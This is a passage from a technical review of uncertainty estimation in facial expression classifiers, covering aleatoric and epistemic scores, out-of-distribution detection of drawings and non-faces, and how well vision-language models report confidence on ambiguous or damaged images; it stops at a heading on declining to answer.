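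Much of the benefit seems to come from using five networks rather than from splitting their uncertainty. Averaged over 30 random seeds, the AUROC was 0.396 for single-network confidence, 0.453 for the ensemble's total uncertainty and 0.492 for its epistemic part, so more than half of the gain was present before the split.

Inoshita and Ueno argue that no single score could both reject unfamiliar images and keep ambiguous faces, because any such score would be high for both. Their test doesn't support this, because it uses only the epistemic threshold and so compares one single score with another. A single score that was high for unfamiliar images and low for ambiguous faces would pass the test. The aleatoric score is used instead to divide the images that aren't rejected into clear and ambiguous ones, and the routing figures don't measure how well it does that.

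The paper recommends the simpler method, single-network confidence, for someone who only wants fewer wrong labels. When a system withholds its least certain answers, confidence leaves fewer errors than the epistemic score. The area under the error curve was 0.073 for confidence and 0.086 for the epistemic score (lower is better).

### Two scores that rise and fall together

The same overlap appears with ordinary photographs. Mucsányi and colleagues compared nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 object labels. Twelve of the methods are distributional, meaning they give a range of predictions for each image, so the decomposition formula applies to them. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores was at least 0.78 for all twelve and as high as 0.99 for some. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the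 twelve.

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) points out that the aleatoric scores in that benchmark were about as good as the epistemic scores at detecting unfamiliar images, and that the epistemic scores were about as good as the aleatoric scores at predicting human disagreement. The name of a score therefore gave little information about what it would find.

Mucsányi and colleagues considered whether the images themselves could make the two scores correlate. ImageNet has fewer training examples of the kinds of image that people find ambiguous, so the same photographs may be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. They estimated that this overlap accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

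They also found a pair of scores that barely overlap. One is ordinary confidence, and the other is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. For a feature vector $z$ and a label whose training images have average features $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared distance is

$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

The covariance matrix accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 0.1, a difference of 0.5 is ordinary for the first but five standard deviations for the second. The score uses the distance to the nearest label, so an image far from every label counts as unfamiliar.

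This distance is close to what a two-score system needs. Its rank correlation with ordinary confidence was only 0.15, and it detected slightly corrupted photographs better than the other methods. It had almost no correlation with human disagreement, whereas nearly all the others had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46.

However, the researchers had tuned the Mahalanobis method on the same kinds of corruption at the same severity, level two of five. At level three, its advantage over the other methods disappeared. The experiment shows that two nearly independent scores are possible when one is built to detect a known kind of damage. It gives less reason to expect the same success with problems not included in the tuning, such as a hand over the face or a scratched lens.

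### When is a correlation a fault?

De Jong and colleagues object that a high correlation doesn't prove that the scores mix the two kinds of uncertainty. If the ambiguous expressions in a collection are also rare, the same faces will have high uncertainty of both kinds, so even two accurate scores will be correlated. To test whether a score responds to the other kind of uncertainty, researchers have to change one kind while holding the other constant.

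They did this in two experiments. In one, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. Less data should raise epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty alone. In the other, they shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training images, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty and have little effect on epistemic uncertainty. In each experiment, they used the loss of accuracy to measure how much uncertainty they had added, and calculated the correlation between that loss and both scores.

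For a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the results were:

| Score and what the researchers changed | Ideal correlation | Size of measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric score, shuffled labels | 1 | 0.999 |
| Epistemic score, amount of data | 1 | 0.974 |
| Epistemic score, shuffled labels | 0 | 0.015 |
| Aleatoric score, amount of data | 0 | 0.947 |

The epistemic score behaved almost exactly as it should. The aleatoric score also changed with the amount of training data, though it should not. The table shows only the size of that correlation, not its direction, but in the networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the aleatoric score usually rose as the training data grew. A low aleatoric score could therefore mean that the network had seen too few examples, not that the image was clear.

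Total uncertainty rises when labels are shuffled and when data are removed, so it would pass the tests in the first two rows without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues therefore insist on also testing that each score does not respond to changes that should not affect it.

The paper goes further than this argument allows when it describes a high correlation on a dataset like ImageNet as a sign of a well-calibrated model. If the two true quantities are correlated, accurate scores will be too, but correlated scores aren't necessarily accurate. For example, two copies of the same score have a correlation of 1 even if that score is inaccurate. The experiments also compare averages over whole datasets, and the researchers acknowledge that good averages don't guarantee separation for individual images, which is needed to flag an image.

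De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights and compared them with an ensemble trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks had much smaller epistemic scores, and the correlation of those scores with label shuffling was above 0.9, compared with 0.31 for the ensemble, so the two kinds of uncertainty were almost completely mixed. Inoshita and Ueno also started all five networks in their system for faces from the same pretrained weights. This may be partly why their epistemic score followed annotator disagreement so closely, although a different pretrained model and different images could behave differently.

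### Measuring the true amounts

With enough human labels per image, researchers can estimate how strongly the two kinds of uncertainty are really related. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026) used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. When a network learns vote shares with cross-entropy loss, the expected loss is the entropy of the labels plus a term for the mismatch between the labels and the prediction. The entropy is the true aleatoric uncertainty, because even a perfect model could not remove it. Paplhám and colleagues call the mismatch term the regret and treat it as the true epistemic uncertainty. If votes for a face are split evenly between fear and surprise, a prediction of 0.5 for each has no regret. A prediction of 0.9 for fear and 0.1 for surprise has a regret of about 0.74 bits, although the votes are the same.

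On CIFAR-10H, the two true amounts had a correlation of 0.87, so much of the correlation between scores on CIFAR-10 could be genuine. This supports the objection de Jong and colleagues raised. The true amounts are probably correlated because the networks make most of their mistakes on images that people also find hard. The estimate of 0.45 for ImageNet was much lower, but it came from a different collection and used a model's own epistemic score in place of the regret.

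Paplhám and colleagues then asked how much two scores help compared with one. They proved that the best rule for withholding answers, for any combination of limits on total loss and regret, applies a threshold to

$$(1-\lambda)\,A + \lambda\,E$$

where $A$ and $E$ are the true aleatoric and epistemic amounts and $\lambda$ lies between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the rule withholds images with high total uncertainty, and at 1 it considers only the regret. A method with two accurate scores could follow this rule for every value of $\lambda$, while a method with one score generally could not.

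Most of the datasets could not show whether this works in practice, because total loss and regret ranked the images in nearly the same order. The orders clearly differed in two image collections, Pig and Treeversity#6, so two scores could have helped there. For these collections, the researchers measured how far fourteen methods fell short of the best possible results, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. Combining a method's two scores reduced this gap by only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6 compared with its better single score, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28.

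### Entropy for ambiguity, feature density for unfamiliarity

Instead of splitting one quantity, a system can compute two different ones. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, take the entropy of a single network's prediction as the measure of ambiguity. For unfamiliarity they use feature density, which is high when an image's features resemble those of many training images. The method works as follows:

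1. Train one classifier in the usual way, with a constraint on how its layers transform the image.
2. For each label, calculate the average and covariance of the training images' features, and fit a Gaussian distribution to them.
3. For a new image, add up the densities of these distributions at its features, weighting each by how common its label is.
4. If the density is low, treat the image as unfamiliar and ignore the entropy.
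5. If the density is high, use the entropy to decide whether the image is clear or ambiguous.

The order matters because entropy is unreliable for unfamiliar images. Mukhoti and colleagues prove this with the decomposition formula. Suppose an ensemble has a total uncertainty of 1 bit for both a drawing and an ambiguous photograph, but the epistemic part is 0.9 bits for the drawing and 0.1 bits for the photograph. The average entropy of the individual networks is then 0.1 bits for the drawing and 0.9 bits for the photograph, so at least one network must give the drawing a lower entropy than the photograph. If that network were used alone, the drawing would look like the clearer image.

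The demonstration used handwritten digits. The training data included ordinary digits and specially made ambiguous ones, such as a shape that could be read as two numbers. Pictures of clothes served as unfamiliar images. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but the clothes could have any entropy. Density separated digits from clothes but did not distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones. The two-step rule relies on this difference between the scores.

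The constraint in step 1 is there to prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps an unfamiliar image to features like those of a familiar one. The training encourages the network $f$ to satisfy

$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \leq d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big) \leq K_U\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

for fixed constants $K_L$ and $K_U$, where $d$ is a distance between images or between their features. The lower limit keeps different images apart, and the upper limit keeps small changes from having large effects. In the digit experiment, two networks without the constraint gave clothes and digits overlapping densities. This is the weakness that the frozen face recogniser may have had in 2019, when it could have given a drawing the features of an ordinary frowning face.

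Density detected unfamiliar photographs well in one test and poorly in another. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it detected pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for entropy and 0.972 for disagreement in an ensemble of five. The other test used ImageNet-O, a set of difficult photographs of objects outside ImageNet's labels. Density from a ResNet-50 network reached only 0.594, while entropy was near chance at 0.507 and disagreement among three networks reached 0.555. With an older design that lacked the constraint, density fell to 0.517, below the ensemble's 0.566.

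In the ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, this method was the worst at detecting slightly corrupted photographs, with an AUROC of 0.675. Mukhoti and colleagues had reported good results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so success on small pictures evidently didn't carry over. Mucsányi and colleagues also found that, across methods, the ranking on CIFAR-10 was a poor guide to the ranking on ImageNet for nine of their thirteen tasks.

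For faces, feature density would have the advantage of not depending on disagreement between networks. The wide-eyed photograph should have a high density and a high entropy, and the drawing a low density. The face with a hand over the mouth would have a low density if the training data contained few covered faces, and the system would treat it as unfamiliar. If covered faces were common in training, its density would be high and the system would classify it as ambiguous, although the mouth is just as hidden in both cases.

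### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A score that detects unfamiliar images perfectly may still be poor at predicting mistakes. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible detector of unfamiliar images compares how common an image is among unfamiliar inputs with how common it is in the training data. This ratio doesn't depend on the image's label or on whether the model classifies it correctly. A clear drawing of a smile may be very unlike the training photographs and still get the right label.

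They ranked the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H twice, by how well each epistemic score detected unfamiliar images and by how well it identified regret. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 for images fairly similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. Inoshita and Ueno's test on artificial damage therefore measured whether their epistemic score responds to a change in the image. It doesn't establish that the score identifies the faces on which the networks are most likely to be wrong.

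Researchers do not agree on what counts as epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a case where only two plausible models remain, and they predict opposite answers with full confidence. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of plausible models that remain, it is close to zero. If it means distance from the training data, the example doesn't give enough information to determine it.

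*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) uses the term in yet another way, counting divergent human annotations as a source of epistemic uncertainty, whereas Inoshita and Ueno count them as aleatoric. The paper also points out that, whichever name is used, annotators can disagree about a perfectly familiar image and all find an unfamiliar one obvious. A reviewer who receives a flag marked "epistemic" needs to know which meaning the developers intended.

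### Learning ambiguity directly from people

Some newer systems avoid part of the problem by training the ambiguity score on human disagreement and computing the epistemic score separately. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) does this with APPA-REAL, a collection of 7,591 faces with several people's guesses at each person's age. The network predicts the average guess and the standard deviation of the guesses. It learns the standard deviation from the real spread for each face, whereas an ordinary learned variance is inferred from the network's own errors. For the epistemic score, the study compares Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and two related methods. It also varies the amount of training data to see how each kind of uncertainty changes.

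Human labels improved the aleatoric score in a test on text. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), that score had a correlation of 0.785 with its target when the researchers trained it on annotator disagreement, and 0.523 when they used a learned variance without those labels. The epistemic score's correlation with its own target stayed between 0.279 and 0.287 whichever way they trained the aleatoric score. Changing the aleatoric score therefore barely affected the epistemic score, but the epistemic score remained weak because keeping it separate did not make it more accurate.

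## What happens when the image is a drawing or shows no face?

Unlike a blurred photograph, which has lost evidence, a clear drawing can make an expression more obvious than a photograph would. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2019) note in *Cartoon Face Recognition* that most cartoon characters have exaggerated or humorous expressions. Kendall, Raffaelli and colleagues (2016) found in *Iconic faces are not real faces* that people detect emotion better as faces become more iconic, meaning closer to a simplified symbol such as an emoticon. This advantage may not hold for every expression, since *The Influence of Key Facial Features on Recognition of Emotion* found that the difference in accuracy between cartoon and real faces depended on the emotion.

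The same drawing differs in almost every detail from the photographs used to train a classifier. According to *An event-related potential comparison of facial expression processing*, cartoon faces usually have larger eyes, smaller noses and finer skin texture than real ones. A pencil drawing has lines and blank paper where a photograph has skin and shadow.

Whether a program should flag a drawing depends on what the program is for. If it labels expressions in comics, a drawing with an obvious smile is an ordinary input, and flagging it would waste a reviewer's time. A program that tracks students' expressions during online lessons might receive the same drawing because a student uses it as a profile picture. "Happiness" would correctly label the drawing but wouldn't show how the student feels, so the program should discard the image even if the classifier is confident. If the image shows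 no face, only an empty chair for example, every expression label is wrong.

### How datasets label drawings

AffectNet's annotation rules put drawn, painted and animated faces in a "non-face" category, together with pictures that contain no face. Training only on its expression labels therefore excludes most drawings, so a drawing is an out-of-distribution input for the resulting classifier.

The FER+ paper by Barsoum and colleagues gives no rule for drawings, so one annotator could reasonably vote for happiness on a smiling cartoon while another votes "not a face". FER+ relabels the images of FER2013, which include cartoon faces according to *Research on facial expression recognition based on Multimodal data fusion* (2021). FER2013 also includes some images without faces, although people filtered the collection when it was made. *VAD-Net* (2025), which adds new emotion ratings to FER2013,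 removed these images.

Researchers who leave out the images voted "not a face" still keep any drawing that most annotators labelled with an expression. A smiling cartoon could therefore be a training example of happiness in FER+ but a non-face in AffectNet. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to pick out the drawings in FER+ and count the votes each one received.

Other collections contain only drawn characters. *Deep-Emotion* (2019) tests an expression network on collections of real faces and on FERG, which has 55,767 labelled faces of six stylised characters. A network trained on FERG may classify these characters confidently and correctly, so a low uncertainty score can't show that an image is a photograph.

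### Why an unfamiliar image can get a confident label

Unfortunately, a classifier's probabilities can become less even as an image becomes less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this happens in almost every direction for a very common type of network.

A classifier with two labels and a single linear layer is enough to see why. If the layer has no constant terms, doubling every number in the input also doubles the difference between the two logits:

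| Input | Difference between logits | Probability of the top label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.73 |
| Multiplied by 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Multiplied by 4 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Multiplied by 8 | 8 | 0.9997 |

Multiplying the input adds no evidence for either label, but the probability approaches 1.

Deep networks are not linear, but many are made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof uses this property:

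1. As long as the same units stay on and the same units stay off, the whole network is a linear formula plus constants.
2. There are finitely many on-off patterns, and a straight line can't leave the region for one pattern and later return to it. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, the pattern must eventually stop changing.
3. From then on, the logit for label $k$ is $f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed.
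4. The label with the largest $v_k^\top x$ pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

The result holds for almost every direction, not all, because two labels can tie for the largest value in step 4. It also requires that no two labels have the same $v_k$, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that $\alpha$ has to be larger. Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, don't have this problem. Their outputs depend on the distance to stored points, and Hein and colleagues show that their probabilities become almost equal far from the data.

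Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range. To test how much of the effect remains, they multiplied images of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. For four networks, each trained on a different dataset, 98.7% to 99.9% of these images still got a confidence above 95%. The median multiplier for the network trained on CIFAR-10 was 8.1, which pushes about seven-eighths of the pixel values to the maximum and leaves a mostly white image with coloured specks.

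Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give every label the same probability on noise, including slightly altered noise images chosen to produce the highest confidence. For CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the average confidence was:

| Images tested | Ordinary training | Training that includes noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects and animals) | 0.764 | 0.764 |
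| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |

The training worked perfectly on noise and helped a great deal with house numbers, but it made no difference with photographs of other things. It might not help with drawings.

The ordinary network's confidence still separated unfamiliar images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 0.850. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures would also accept 78% of the house numbers.

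When a classifier confidently labels a drawing, a likely reason is that the drawing contains the features the classifier relies on. For example, a network that has learned to tell surprise from a neutral expression by how wide the eyes are might confidently label a calm cartoon character with wide eyes as surprised. The theorem doesn't explain such labels, because a drawing is not a photograph multiplied by a constant.

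Exaggeration might also make a network more confident in the right answer. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) took laser scans of 140 heads and exaggerated each face's distinctive features by 25%. A face recogniser trained on ordinary photographs identified the exaggerated faces more accurately than the originals, because exaggeration made different people's embeddings less similar. Exaggerating a smile could likewise move it further from a frown in an expression network's features. The study used realistic three-dimensional faces instead of drawings and didn't measure confidence, so this is only an analogy.

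### Calibration on sketches

Researchers often test calibration on two collections of artistic images, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) describes ImageNet-Sketch as 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering the 1,000 object labels of ImageNet, and ImageNet-R as 30,000 artistic renditions covering 200 of those labels.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) reports a calibration error above 55% on ImageNet-Sketch before any correction. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so an error of 55% could mean an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 20%. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower errors for a ResNet-50 network on the same sketches, 22.32% apparently before recalibration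 and 0.92% after it. The starting errors differ too much to assume either one for another classifier.

Guo and colleagues divide each image's logits by a number that depends on the gap between the two largest. They learn this relationship from labelled images and report that as few as 50 can be enough. Someone with 50 labelled drawings could try the same method. A correction learned only from photographs may not work on drawings.

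Neither study measured how well calibrated an expression classifier is on drawn faces. Sketches of objects lose colour and texture, which may matter more for telling dog breeds apart than for recognising a smile. Calibration error also doesn't measure whether a classifier is less confident on sketches than on photographs, as it would have to be for low confidence to flag drawings.

Dong and colleagues prove that unfamiliar images need not make calibration worse. Let $S$ be the probabilities that the classifier outputs for an image $X$. For each label $k$, calibration is the same on photographs and drawings exactly when

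$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\big[P(Y=k \mid X) \mid S\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{drawings}}\big[P(Y=k \mid X) \mid S\big]$$

A classifier may output 0.8 for happiness and 0.2 for surprise for some photographs and some drawings. If 80% of those photographs and 80% of those drawings really show happiness, its confidence is equally reliable for both, no matter how different they look. If only half of the drawings do, the classifier is overconfident on drawings. We can't infer from the theorem which case is more common.

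They turn this condition into a training loss that penalises differences between the condition's two sides. The loss needs drawings but no labels for them, because an extra output layer estimates $P(Y=k \mid X)$. But this layer learns from the labelled photographs, and if its estimates are wrong for drawings, the loss can be low while the confidence on drawings is still wrong.

### Do out-of-distribution scores measure the right thing?

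Finding drawings means detecting images that come from a different source than the training photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual scores measure something else. Entropy and maximum probability show whether the classifier's prediction is split between labels, and feature distance shows whether the image has unusual features. Training a network to tell smiles from frowns does not require it to learn the difference between drawings and photographs.

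Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Ordinary photographs can also produce uncertain predictions. Many in ImageNet show several objects and so have more than one reasonable label. Scores based on the network's output separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

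Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty, which is supposed to measure what a model hasn't learned, is also unreliable for detecting drawings, because it concerns which label is right and shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited photographs, the plausible models would all agree, but people could still upload drawings. In their test with three labels, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as they added training data. That test varied only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, so it illustrates the argument better than it predicts how an ensemble of whole networks would behave.

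Another approach is to train the classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images. This improved detection of new kinds of object in most tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images that still had a correct label. Li and colleagues count turning a photograph into a cartoon as this kind of alteration. For a program that should label drawn smiles, the loss of accuracy could matter more than the better detection.

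Detection of unfamiliar images improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate roughly the best performance any method using those features could reach. On a difficult collection, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the largest DINOv2 network.

These results rule out a guarantee, but a score can still be useful. Li and colleagues accept that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and in the tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, feature density detected images of house numbers almost perfectly. A score that catches most drawings may be worth having, whatever it was designed to measure. A developer would have to test it on drawings, though, because good results on one kind of unfamiliar image may not carry over to another. When Li and colleagues selected the features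 that worked best for detecting one unfamiliar collection of images, detection of other collections got worse.

### Detecting drawings and missing faces directly

A developer who knows that the inputs will include drawings can train a separate classifier to tell drawings from photographs. Its output wouldn't depend on how easy the expression is to label, so it could flag a cartoon with an obvious smile without flagging an ambiguous photograph.

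The classifier would still need varied examples. In a related test, Li and colleagues added a label for unfamiliar images to a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples for the new label. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A classifier that learned what drawings look like from pencil sketches might similarly miss a realistic oil painting.

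Li and colleagues consider the extra label unrealistic in many cases because unfamiliar inputs differ each time. That objection is weaker for drawings, which developers can collect in advance. Zheng and colleagues, for example, built a dataset of 389,678 images of 5,013 cartoon characters.

The new classifier needs features that differ between photographs and drawings. To recognise cartoon characters, Zheng and colleagues trained a network on human and cartoon faces together and deliberately made it hard to tell from its features which kind of face an image showed. This can help the network apply what it has learned from photographs to cartoons, but it removes the information needed to distinguish them. An expression network trained to work equally well on photographs and drawings would therefore be a poor basis for detecting drawings.

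Many systems also run a face detector first and pass on only the areas where it finds a face. This is the most direct check for an empty chair. A drawing may pass this check, depending on how the detector was trained. Zheng and colleagues labelled 109,810 cartoon faces in 60,000 images, then trained a detector on 80% of the images plus photographs of human faces. On the remaining cartoon images, it reached a mean average precision of 89%, a measure that falls when a detector misses faces or reports false ones. A detector like this would pass most cartoons on to the expression classifier. One trained only on photographs might reject more of them, but it would need testing on drawings before anyone relied on it for this.

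An image that the detector rejects never gets an uncertainty score. A reviewer who sees only the highest-scoring images won't see a covered face or readable drawing that the detector missed, so the system should keep a separate list of rejected images. A detector can also mistake a pattern for a face, and a high uncertainty score from the expression classifier may then be the only remaining warning. Inoshita and Ueno's epistemic score helped flag some of these images, since it was higher on average for the 176 non-faces in their test than for ordinary faces.

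## Do vision-language models say when a face is hidden or unclear?

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and generates a written answer. General-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude can label an expression without special training on faces, and can also write, for example, that a hand covers the mouth. Most tests of their uncertainty on damaged images use photographs of food, animals or everyday scenes. The few studies on faces mainly compare the models with people on fully visible faces.

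A developer can get an uncertainty score from a vision-language model by reading the probabilities of the words in its answer, by asking it to state its confidence, or by repeating the question and seeing how much the answers vary.

A vision-language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether a face expresses a particular emotion, then divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.54 and "no" has 0.36, the score is 0.6. The score means little if neither word was a likely reply. Three of their eleven models gave "yes" and "no" less than a millionth of the probability until the researchers began the reply with "Answer:". Companies also often withhold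 token probabilities for their commercial models.

Asking a model to state its confidence, as in "fear (90%)", works with any model that follows the instruction. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, so the percentage may not match the token probabilities.

Repeated answers also work with any model. If ten runs give "fear" six times and "surprise" four times, the entropy is

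$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

Ten human votes with the same split have the same entropy, so we can compare the model's entropy with theirs. The model and the people can have equal entropies and still disagree, since six answers of "anger" and four of "disgust" also give 0.97 bits.

The spread also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. If the model's probabilities are 0.6 for fear and 0.4 for surprise at a temperature of 1, they become about 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5, which lowers the expected entropy to about 0.89 bits. At a temperature of 0, every run gives "fear" and the entropy is zero, although neither the image nor the model has changed.

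### Repeated answers and human ratings of faces

In *Chehre*, Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared models' repeated answers with human ratings. They filmed people acting out 40 emojis and transferred the movements to synthetic faces. About 30 people rated how well each of several labels fitted each clip, from 0 to 3. The researchers selected the 300 clips whose labels people disagreed on most and the 300 they disagreed on least, then had each model rate each of these clips 25 times at a temperature of 0.7.

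The table shows two of their measures. Coverage is the share of people whose ratings had a close match among the model's 25 answers, and it would be above 0.95 if the model reproduced the human variation. The spread gap is how much the typical distance between two people's ratings differed from the typical distance between two of the model's answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Coverage, disputed clips | Coverage, clear clips | Spread gap, disputed clips | Spread gap, clear clips |
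|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.27 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.71 |

The spread gap was larger on the disputed clips for all five models. The low coverage suggests that the models' answers varied too little. If so, their spread did not grow as much as human disagreement did. But these measures only compare amounts of variation, so they don't show whether the models' answers varied most on the clips people disputed.

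Azari and colleagues also tried giving the model a different personality in each run, such as friendly or submissive. This raised GPT-5.6-Terra's coverage of disputed clips from 0.40 to 0.56. But some of the variation between runs then comes from the personalities, so it measures uncertainty about the face less directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-5.6 all now have successors.

Token probabilities may hold information that repeated answers miss. Hallmen and colleagues used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the five emotions the experts agreed on most, two experts had an average kappa of 0.468. The models' written ratings reached 0.425 against a single expert, and averaging sixteen sampled replies gave 0.424. Ratings based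 on the probability of "yes" reached 0.553.

That comparison favours the probabilities somewhat, because the written replies had to cover all 40 emotions at once. In a further test, the models rated one emotion at a time with a digit from 0 to 7. The printed digit scored 0.472, and the probability-weighted average of the digits scored 0.521, so about half of the original gain came from asking a simpler question.

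For one portrait, Gemma-4-12B's written answer listed ten emotions but left out elation, which three of the four experts had marked as present. The model's probability of "yes" for elation was 0.011, which was higher than for 84% of the portraits. This probability was far too low, but it was still useful for ranking the portraits.

The advantage was much smaller on real photographs. On 2,052 pictures of people posing six expressions, reading probabilities raised average accuracy by three percentage points. When the researchers left out neutral faces, reading probabilities lowered accuracy by almost two points across the ten models whose written answers passed a validity check. The researchers measured agreement about which emotions a face shows, but did not test whether the probabilities identify the faces that people disagree about.

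People may disagree about a face even when all the model answers agree. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight ordinary image classifiers on FER+, the collection with about ten votes per face. On 33.5% of the test faces, all eight classifiers chose the same label but the annotators were divided. This figure includes faces with a single dissenting vote, and even if 95% of people would choose the same label, ten voters would be unanimous only 60% of the time. The annotators were divided on 59% of the faces where the classifiers agreed, compared with 88% of those where the classifiers disagreed. Disagreement between the classifiers was therefore a useful sign of ambiguity, but agreement was only weak evidence that an expression was clear.

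### Confidence on damaged photographs

The evidence on damaged images comes from general photographs. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all since replaced by newer models. They added random noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five levels of severity and asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

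On 36 everyday questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, while average confidence stayed fairly stable. On 29 harder questions, accuracy was lower and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly. Most stated confidence values stayed between 80% and 100%. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified an ear tag with 95% confidence. At the second level of noise, it said there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

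*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on the same answers. The test used 100 food photographs, with four possible labels each, and six kinds of damage: compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and reduced resolution. The two models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, are small enough to run on ordinary computers, and Qwen has since replaced the Qwen2-VL generation. The AUROC in the table measures how well each kind of confidence separated Qwen2-VL-2B's right answers from its wrong ones.

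| Images | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 for every kind and level of damage. Token probability did better except in severe low light, but several of these results depend on very few mistakes. The first row, with 99% accuracy on 100 photographs, shows only where the one wrong answer ranked. The results for glare are more informative because they include 13 wrong answers.

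In severe low light, accuracy fell by 77 percentage points to 22%, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and average token probability by 0.06. A confidence threshold set on good photographs would probably accept most of these dark ones.

The way token probabilities are averaged may be part of the problem. Suppose the model writes the name of a dish in four tokens. It gives the first a probability of 0.4, and the other three are nearly certain once the first is chosen. The average is about 0.85, even though the choice of dish was close to a guess. Token probabilities can also barely vary. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an almost constant confidence of about 0.999 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a set of questions about everyday photographs.

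### Declining to answer

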